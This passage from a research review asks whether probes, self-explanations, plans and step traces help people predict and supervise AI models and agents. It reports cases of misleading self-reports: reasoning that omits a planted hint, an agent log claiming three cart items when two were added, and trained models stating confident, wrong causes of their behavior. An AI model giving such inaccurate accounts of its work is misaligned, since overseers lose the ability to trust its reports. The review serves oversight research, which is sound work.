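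| Route changed | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Probe's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. Any disturbance of the short route may therefore produce some of the effect in the first two layers. The probe's weights outperformed random ones most clearly for boxes in the third layer, where they succeeded about twenty times as often.

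In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up to their work on another DRC network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected them one at a time and found 59 that carry the future path of a box or of the agent. When they erased what these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

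The connections between channels show how the paths grow. A high value for "right" on one square raises the value for "right" on the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. When there are two routes for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The team's earlier study used probes to show that the network holds plans, and this one explains how the network builds them. The researchers found the same kinds of connections in four other networks that they trained separately.

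They also found that the network's path channels do not record a route's length. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so an ideal planner always takes the shorter of two routes. The network usually does too, but only because a short path joins box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. An observer who knows the mechanism could expect such exceptions, which can't be deduced from the game's rules and rewards alone.

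### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers train them partly to study planning. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program, and its developers built it to win. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo Tree Search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without search, the network chooses a move after one pass through its 15 layers.

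The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each has a single winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the third.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed, then copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this changes the probabilities the network gives to moves, its output depended on information held at that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential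 of the 61 unrelated squares would turn 50% into only about 37%.

A probe read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. This is impressive evidence of look-ahead, but it is not the accuracy to expect in an ordinary game, because the researchers kept only puzzles that the network solves, the probe starts from the network's own first move, and the line of play assumes that the opponent makes the best reply. A person could also find the third move in such a puzzle by running a conventional chess engine.

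*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The signal weakened with distance and was faint by the seventh. The parts of the network involved differed between positions: one mattered most when the line ends in checkmate, and another when it does not. In puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing the square of one line's follow-up move often made the network favor the other line, so it seems to compare alternatives. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as the explanation. A bigger difficulty for prediction is that both lines were present at once and the network gave each a probability of about one half.

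### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

Even a clear reading of one line can mislead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) translated the activity after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave a different one. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

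The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move still had an outsized effect, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favored safe positions. When the researchers changed the network's activity to counter that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

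Someone who read the look-ahead in these positions and predicted the sacrifice would be wrong every time. The problem is less common in an ordinary sample, where Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles among 10,000. The same prediction would be right for the complete chess engine given enough search, because the engine then discovers how good the forgotten solutions are and plays them.

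### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it might still choose a later word in advance and write toward it. Anthropic reported the best-known example in 2025, in a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe the finding in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* and test whether it holds for another model.

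Asked to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, *features* for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to one word or idea. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".

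Nainani and colleagues turned this example into a general test with two conditions. First, the feature must encode a later word, meaning that its direct effect on the model's output makes that word one of the most favored. Second, the feature must influence the tokens leading up to that word. Suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. A feature that encodes the word but matters only just before the word appears counts as improvisation.

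Given the same first line, the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion combined to select the word. Both models produced a rhyme, so an observer could not have told from the couplets which had planned.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two abilities that the rabbit example combines. *Forward planning* means that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. *Backward planning* means that the same representation also shapes the words before it, so that the later word fits. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 couplets. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas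 they normally rhyme about 60% of the time.

However, the rest of the line did not prepare for the new rhyme. The models were about as likely to reach it from their original second line as from the altered one. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the sound they needed from the first. This is closer to looking up a requirement than to writing toward a chosen word.

### Where the rhyme information sits

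A model can have information about the coming rhyme at the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the start of the second line. They then copied activity from a couplet whose first line ended in, say, "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright". If the model relies on the rhyme information at the line break, its second line should rhyme with "fear".

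| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. No other model exceeded 7% there, including the smaller ones left out of the table. The others used the first line's last word directly whenever they needed the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, five *attention heads*, the components that copy information between positions, moved nearly all of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break around the 30th of the model's 62 layers.

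The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too wide to be sampling error. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme and did not test whether the earlier words changed to prepare for it, so even Gemma-3-27B may not plan backward.

### How often language models plan

Rhymes are a special case, and Nainani and colleagues also studied 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solves. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label, in some cases because the later word already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced gibberish. Planning could therefore be present in 22% to 82% of the tasks.

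In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second items. The correct command includes the number 1, which selects the second item. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket too soon, and the program failed its test.

The researchers then gave the tasks to the version of Gemma-2-2B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for both a right and a wrong continuation of a formula, and it wrote the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. A person who had seen both sets of features in advance would not have known which continuation the model would write.

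Planning seems to become more common as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". All five models they analyzed, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did well when the right article was "a". The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

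Features for the upcoming noun helped produce the article before it. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had such features but often activated too few of them.

Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B used the line break and the larger Llama-3 70B did not. All of these models are small compared with the strongest ones in use in late 2026, and writing "an accountant" requires planning only one word ahead. How far ahead the strongest models plan internally remains an open question.

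### Signals that are not plans

Hanna and Ameisen argue that reading future words from a model's activity is not enough to show that the model plans. Their example is a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which does not need to plan even though a probe could predict many of its later numbers. This distinction might not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model, because the probe's forecasts would be right whether or not the model plans.

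If a probe relies on activity that merely accompanies the plan, its forecasts will fail when circumstances change and that activity no longer accompanies the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes partly relied on such activity. When they tried to redirect the agent's own movement, interventions based on a probe worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for interventions on the path channels. The difference was much smaller for pushing boxes, at 82.5% against 86.3%.

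A probe also decodes only the information that researchers trained it to decode. The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded show where each box will go but not when. A plan to push the left box first can have the same box arrows as a plan to push the right box first, although the two begin with different moves. Taufeeque and colleagues' channels give some of this timing information, because some represent moves in roughly the next ten steps and others represent later moves.

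Researchers can avoid choosing concepts in advance by trying to decode everything the model is about to write. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a small Llama model's activity at the paragraph break. They measured how similar each reconstruction was to the paragraph the model went on to write.

| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
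|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Model's activity, through a trained decoder | 0.55 |
| Running the model again on the full text so far | 0.82 |

The decoder recovered at least the general subject area in 76% of cases but matched supporting details in only 3%. Reading the model's activity predicted the paragraph about as well as seeing its first few words, and much less well than running the model again. Pochinkov and colleagues count any information about later text as a plan, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently complex decoder could infer plans that the model doesn't have.

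Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress blocks of a model's activity into a small set of codes, rather than reading out particular words, and calculate how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, how far a model plans ahead depends on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not use, so a complete reading of such a model would include text that it never writes.

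### Steering a network and forecasting it

An intervention shows what a network does when somebody changes it, whereas a forecast is about what the network will do unchanged, so success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

The Sokoban channels that carry the agent's own path predict its movements well, but changing them redirected the agent only about half the time, because they affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box. Changing the channels that hold the agent's next action redirected it 99.7% of the time, but those channels predict only that one step.

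In one of Leela's forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues cut a single link that carries information from the third move back to the first, and the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was clearly using its look-ahead, but it almost certainly would not have played the winning move with or without the link.

Some of the methods also depend on hindsight. Nainani and colleagues look for features that encode words the model later wrote. To make a forecast, they would have to examine every feature that points to an unwritten word and decide which of those words will appear. They think this is possible but have not tried it. Chung and colleagues did use a DRC agent's internal activity to forecast its undisturbed moves, but this improved the forecasts less than the plans of explicit planners did.

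None of these studies showed people a decoded plan and measured whether their forecasts improved. The Sokoban arrows would be the easiest to test, since a person can follow them without knowing about neural networks. One group could see only the board, a second the board with the arrows from the agent's first few ticks, and a third the board with a route from an ordinary Sokoban solver. Each group would predict which target each box will reach and whether the agent will solve the level, and the levels should include many that it fails. If the third group predicted as well as the second, any benefit from the arrows would come from knowing a good solution rather than from reading this particular network.

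## Whether a language model's explanation of itself helps predict its answers

A person who wants to know why a language model gave an answer can ask it for an explanation instead of decoding its internal activity. Many agents now run on language models, so supervisors may see this kind of explanation more than any other. Most of the evidence on whether these explanations help people predict what a model will do concerns single answers, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no, rather than long plans.

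### How the test works

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply counterfactual simulation to explanations written in ordinary sentences. In one of its examples, someone asks a model whether eagles can fly. The model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. A reader then has to predict the model's answer to a changed question, whether penguins can fly.

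A reader who has seen only the first question and its answer will probably predict "no", since most people know that penguins can't fly and would expect the model to know it too. A reader who has also seen the explanation should predict "yes". If the model answers "yes", the explanation has led the reader to the right prediction, even though its claim about birds is false. If the model answers "no", it has not applied the rule it stated, and the explanation has led the reader to the wrong prediction.

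Later studies repeat this over many questions, with and without the explanation, to measure the prediction gain.

### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote ten changed questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. They found no implied answer for more than 40% of the changed questions, and the researchers dropped those.

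On the rest, the models gave the answer people expected 77% to 84% of the time. In one case where the answer was unexpected, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues did not run the comparison without explanations, so we cannot tell from the figure of about 80% how much the explanations helped. Excluding the questions that an explanation leaves open also makes explanations that cover only easy cases look better than they are. The study did establish that a convincing explanation does not necessarily help people predict answers. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how often it led to correct predictions, although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.38.

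### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Hong and Roth made the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight university student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of StrategyQA questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. They had to predict yes or no each time.

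| Kind of changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps the key term for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Changes an assumption with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by language models | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this gain would run from about −3 to +7 percentage points. Average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. This combination of higher confidence and little gain in accuracy is close to what sceptics expect of explanations in general. The explanation always came second, so some of the small gain in accuracy may have come from taking a second look.

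People did worse than guessing when the new question changed an assumption. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 if certain conditions held. The new question changed those conditions, and a participant could not tell whether the answer would change too. An explanation written for one set of conditions often doesn't cover what would happen under another.

Hong and Roth also used language models as readers, and these seemed to gain far more: about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as wrong. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 guessed 57% of the time without an explanation from GPT-4 and 91% of the time with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the guesses it made rose only from 84% to 88%. If a coin flip had replaced every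 refusal, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

The model readers were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

### Patients, employees and moral dilemmas

The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who studied 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgments in seven domains, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. The changed questions were mostly real records that differed from the original in one or two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five language models served as readers, and no people took part.

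Every model's explanations helped predict its answers. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, which closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Some of that gap cannot be closed, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models, explanations closed 36% of the gap, while a reader who always knew its most likely answer would have closed 78%.

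The benefit ranged from 6% of the gap for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

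An explanation might help because it contains information specific to the model that wrote it, or only because it reminds the reader which facts usually matter in such cases. Mayne and colleagues tested which by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows how much of the gap each kind of explanation closed.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
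|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so a different model could have given the readers most of what they learned.

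### Key sentences and free explanations

Researchers can also find out what influenced an answer without asking the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth altered parts of a passage and measured the effect on the model's answer. They used a template to put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and compared these statements with explanations that the models wrote freely.

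Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and the changed question was another question about the same passage. The reader, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the model's answer word for word, apart from trivial differences in form, or predict that the model would not answer.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
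| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The selected evidence in a fluent rewording | About 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to +1 |

Quoting one influential sentence from a passage helped readers predict a model's answers more than the reasons the model gave afterward, even though readers already had the whole passage. Rewording the same evidence to be more fluent removed most of the benefit, so here, too, the more pleasant explanation was not more predictive.

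The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less general than the table suggests. On StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues found it about as useful as reasons given after the answer, as did Hong and Roth. Much of its benefit also carried over between models. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

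Some of that benefit may come from overlap between the questions. In one case, the changed question asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The explanation of the original answer already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The reader correctly switched its prediction from a date to no answer, but the explanation had given it most of the information it needed to do so.

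### Training models to write predictive explanations

If a model's explanations do little to help readers predict its answers, developers could train it to write better ones. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its reasoning lets a reader predict its answer to a changed version of the question. When the reader predicts incorrectly, the model rewrites the reasoning until the reader succeeds, and training then favors the rewritten version.

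They first applied this to planted hints, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favors answer B. The reader sees the model's reasoning on a question with the hint and predicts its answer without it. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the hint is that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint and concluded that the act was fine. After training, the model reasoned that the act was wrong, but wrote that it would defer to the user's opinion and again answered that it was fine. A reader could then tell that the answer would change without the hint.

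The score combines how often the reader catches answers that depended on the hint with how often it correctly passes answers that did not. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, the reader caught 12% of hint-driven answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%.

The other test changed the question in more ordinary ways, such as replacing "most" with "least", and accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the explanations accounted for at least part of the gain. On the other two, readers who never saw the reasoning also improved, because training had made the model's answers more consistent. Training on one kind of test did not help on the other. Even among hints, training helped little with those that argued against an answer instead of for one.

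A planted hint is unusually easy to identify as the cause of an answer because there is only one candidate to check, and both the model and the reader can learn to look for it. An ordinary answer could depend on almost anything in the question.

### Odd behavior in realistic conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of behavior whose causes are harder to guess. Their program searches chatbot conversations, most of them real, for behavior that seems unexpected. An AI investigator then makes different edits to the prompt, runs the model 30 times on each version, and records how often the behavior occurs.

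In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that picks a random number. The code takes two inputs, "max" and "min", and with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs. It had apparently relied more on the familiar names than on what the code does.

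Readers in this study see a conversation and a proposed edit, and judge whether the edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is known from the runs. The researchers kept equal numbers of edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and edits that had changed it by at most 15, so that chance variation would rarely determine the right answer.

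Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were asked to explain their own behavior to five other models of very different ability. The explanations did not help any of the five better predict the answers of the model being explained.

A model can give a sensible reason for its answer that doesn't help people predict its other answers. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. Someone who believed this reason would expect the model to pick the show again if the list were reordered. But when the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

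Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports to explain their behavior by naming causes and the edits that would test those causes. The trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones. The models had learned to write confident, specific statements about what would change their behavior, which were often wrong. The strongest readers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so believing these statements was more likely to make their predictions worse.

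Training worked much better when the models only had to answer yes or no about a given edit. Both then predicted the effects about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B. However, a model trained this way only makes predictions and does not explain anything. It also seems to have no special knowledge of itself. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model equally well.

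Claude Opus 4.8 also predicted no better when the researchers gave it three tools that describe the models' internal activity in words or as lists of active features. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior but almost never linked the two. For 479 edits that had changed the behavior, one tool's descriptions stated that the detail caused it in only 3 cases.

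### Why the two sets of results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. One study involved yes-or-no judgments about tidy records, and the other involved mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations.

A patient's record in the heart disease task has nine features. If an explanation names three of them and the changed question alters two at random, the explanation has a 58% chance of naming at least one altered feature. A long conversation contains hundreds of details that an edit could alter, and an explanation can mention only a few, so it could be less likely to mention an altered one.

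Karvonen and colleagues kept only behavior that seemed unexpected, which ordinary reasons are least likely to account for. Their result therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless in the average conversation, though supervisors most need to predict the unexpected cases.

Other results fit this suggestion. Mayne and colleagues found large differences between domains within a single study, and Hase and Potts's method gained 35 points on one kind of question and 2 on another. Differences between the models seem less likely to be the cause, since both studies explained models from the Qwen 3 family and included mid-sized Gemma 3 models among the readers.

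The suggestion remains untested, because the two studies also used different prompts for explanations and gave readers different prediction tasks. A direct test would keep the models, readers and instructions the same and change only the material. Researchers could start with patient records, then put the same facts in a long email from a doctor, and then add details that might influence the model but have no medical importance. If the explanations helped less at each step, the likely reason would be the number of possible causes.

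### When simulated readers bypass the explanation

Apart from the work of Chen and colleagues and Hong and Roth's study of 28 volunteers, all of these results come from language models acting as readers. Model readers are attractive because they are cheap. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 24,000 test settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They present model readers as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for those studies.

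In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated and extended that work. They found two ways a simulated reader could score well without learning anything about the system it was predicting. The systems were text classifiers, which sort film reviews, news stories or short biographies into categories.

Readers can predict a system's answer by doing the task themselves and assuming that the system gave the same answer. On one set of film reviews, the readers' predictions matched the true category almost every time, whatever explanation they received.

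For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone is not a dentist. The first explanation is clearly better, but readers scored 71.2% on average with either. Explicitly telling readers to imitate the system generally lowered their scores.

Researchers can block this shortcut by hiding the category names, so that the reader has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2". But an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues built an explanation that did only this, with no information about how the classifier works, and it beat every real method.

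The readers in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and used no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger readers may be less prone to either problem. The findings still affect how to interpret studies without people. An explanation may produce no gain because it contains nothing useful or because the reader ignored it, and it may produce a gain by describing the model or only by helping the reader do the task.

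Reader inattention is unlikely to explain the null result of Karvonen and colleagues. The strong readers did worse with the trained explanations, so they can't have ignored them. The second ambiguity is a concern in the work of Mayne and colleagues, because other models' explanations helped nearly as much as a model's own.

Swapping explanations is an easy way to detect both problems. If readers predict just as well with an explanation from an unrelated question, they are not using the explanation's content. Chen and colleagues ran a related check in which models had to defend the answer they had not chosen. The share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%, so the readers were following the explanations.

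Even an attentive simulated reader may not show how much people would gain from an explanation. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers almost as well as they agreed with one another, but the readers only had to judge what an explanation implied. When Hong and Roth asked for actual predictions, agreement was far lower. The volunteers in their study gained only 2 points. People might have been expected to gain the most, because weak model readers gained more than strong ones and people know less than a language model about many topics.

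### From single answers to long plans

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to testing agents. About 9% of the conversations in their main collection involved tools or standing instructions to the model. In one, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma-3-27B looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using that name when the investigator changed the setting. Without that test, a reader might suppose that Gemma chose the name because xqc is a famous streamer.

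Agents make many choices like this one, and they read far more text that could influence them than a chatbot answering a single question. If explanations are weaker in realistic conversations because there are many possible causes, the same problem should weaken them at least as much for agents.

Small gains in predicting single answers also leave most long runs unpredictable. Suppose an explanation raised a reader's accuracy on each decision from 70% to 77%, a gain within the range that Mayne and colleagues found. If errors were independent, the reader would still predict all five decisions correctly in only 27% of five-decision runs.

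Researchers could easily apply this test to agents. They could stop an agent in the middle of a task, change one search result or one line of its notes, run it 30 times from that point, and ask readers to predict whether its next action would change. Predicting the rest of the task would be harder, because errors accumulate and because an explanation given at the start can't take account of search results the agent has not yet seen. Readers would probably need a new explanation after each important discovery.

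## Whether seeing an agent's plan and steps helps the people who supervise it

Many agents built on language models show a plan before they start and a record of their steps as they work. A supervisor might use these to predict what the agent will do next, or to check its work afterward. Checking does not require prediction, since a supervisor can find a wrong total on an invoice by adding it up again, without knowing what the agent will do with the next invoice.

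Suppose someone asks an agent whether annual aquarium passes would cost a family less than daily tickets. The agent could show four kinds of text, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Display | Example | What it could tell a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan | "Find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare" | The order of the main steps, but not what happens if a price is missing |
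| Running trace | "No child price on this page, so I'll search elsewhere" | The next step or two, while there is still time to intervene |
| Summary | "I compared prices from the aquarium's website" | How the agent usually works, with most details left out |
| After-the-fact explanation | "Passes are cheaper because you plan four visits" | How the agent might answer a similar question |

After-the-fact explanations have had mixed results in tests of whether they help people predict a system's answers to changed questions. Research on plans and traces has mostly measured people's trust in them and ability to spot errors.

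### Trusting a plan before the agent carries it out

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as a payment. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. About half, including some of the same people, could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own. This made four groups, one of which could change nothing.

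Before the agent started, participants said whether they trusted that the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as justified only if the plan deserved the top quality rating. By this standard, people who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart.

Their answers can also serve as rough forecasts to compare with what the agent did. The table shows results for the group that could not change anything.

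| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. Assuming trust was unrelated to which runs of a given task succeeded, people's answers matched the outcome about 53% of the time, and always predicting success would have done just as well. The comparison is a little unfair to participants, because they were asked whether the plan *could* work, not whether it would.

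The two worst failures had different causes. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, so a careful reader could have foreseen the problem. The trip plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed. Across the study, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still failed, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action.

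Seeing the steps helped somewhat. After execution, the group that couldn't change anything judged 66% of the results correctly. But they were right only 48% of the time about the currency exchange and 37% of the time about the trip, so most still didn't notice that the itinerary was unsuitable.

Letting people edit the agent's plans and control its individual actions had mixed effects. Editing plans raised success on the currency task from 0% to about 12%, but people also made some good plans worse, and success on the alarm task fell from about 92% to 78%. Controlling individual actions raised success on the trip task from about 5% to 22%. Overall, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those with neither, which was not a significant difference.

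He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look right. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so a newer agent would probably fail less often on these tasks. People who trusted every plan would then be right more often, but they would still not foresee the remaining failures.

### Checking the work of a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, screenshots and summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

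In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using these basic traces. One was the aquarium question, for a family of four planning four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the agent had added only two.

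Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. A supervisor who works this way reads the trace too late to use it to predict what the agent will do. This matters when the agent is making a payment, though it may not when the agent is only comparing prices.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. But each display was used for different tasks and included only two wrong answers, so the tasks could account for the differences.

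People who accepted wrong answers often commented that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps even if the agent carried one of them out badly. Similarly, the correct plan for the trip to Japan did not show that the GPT-3.5 agent would choose an unsuitable itinerary.

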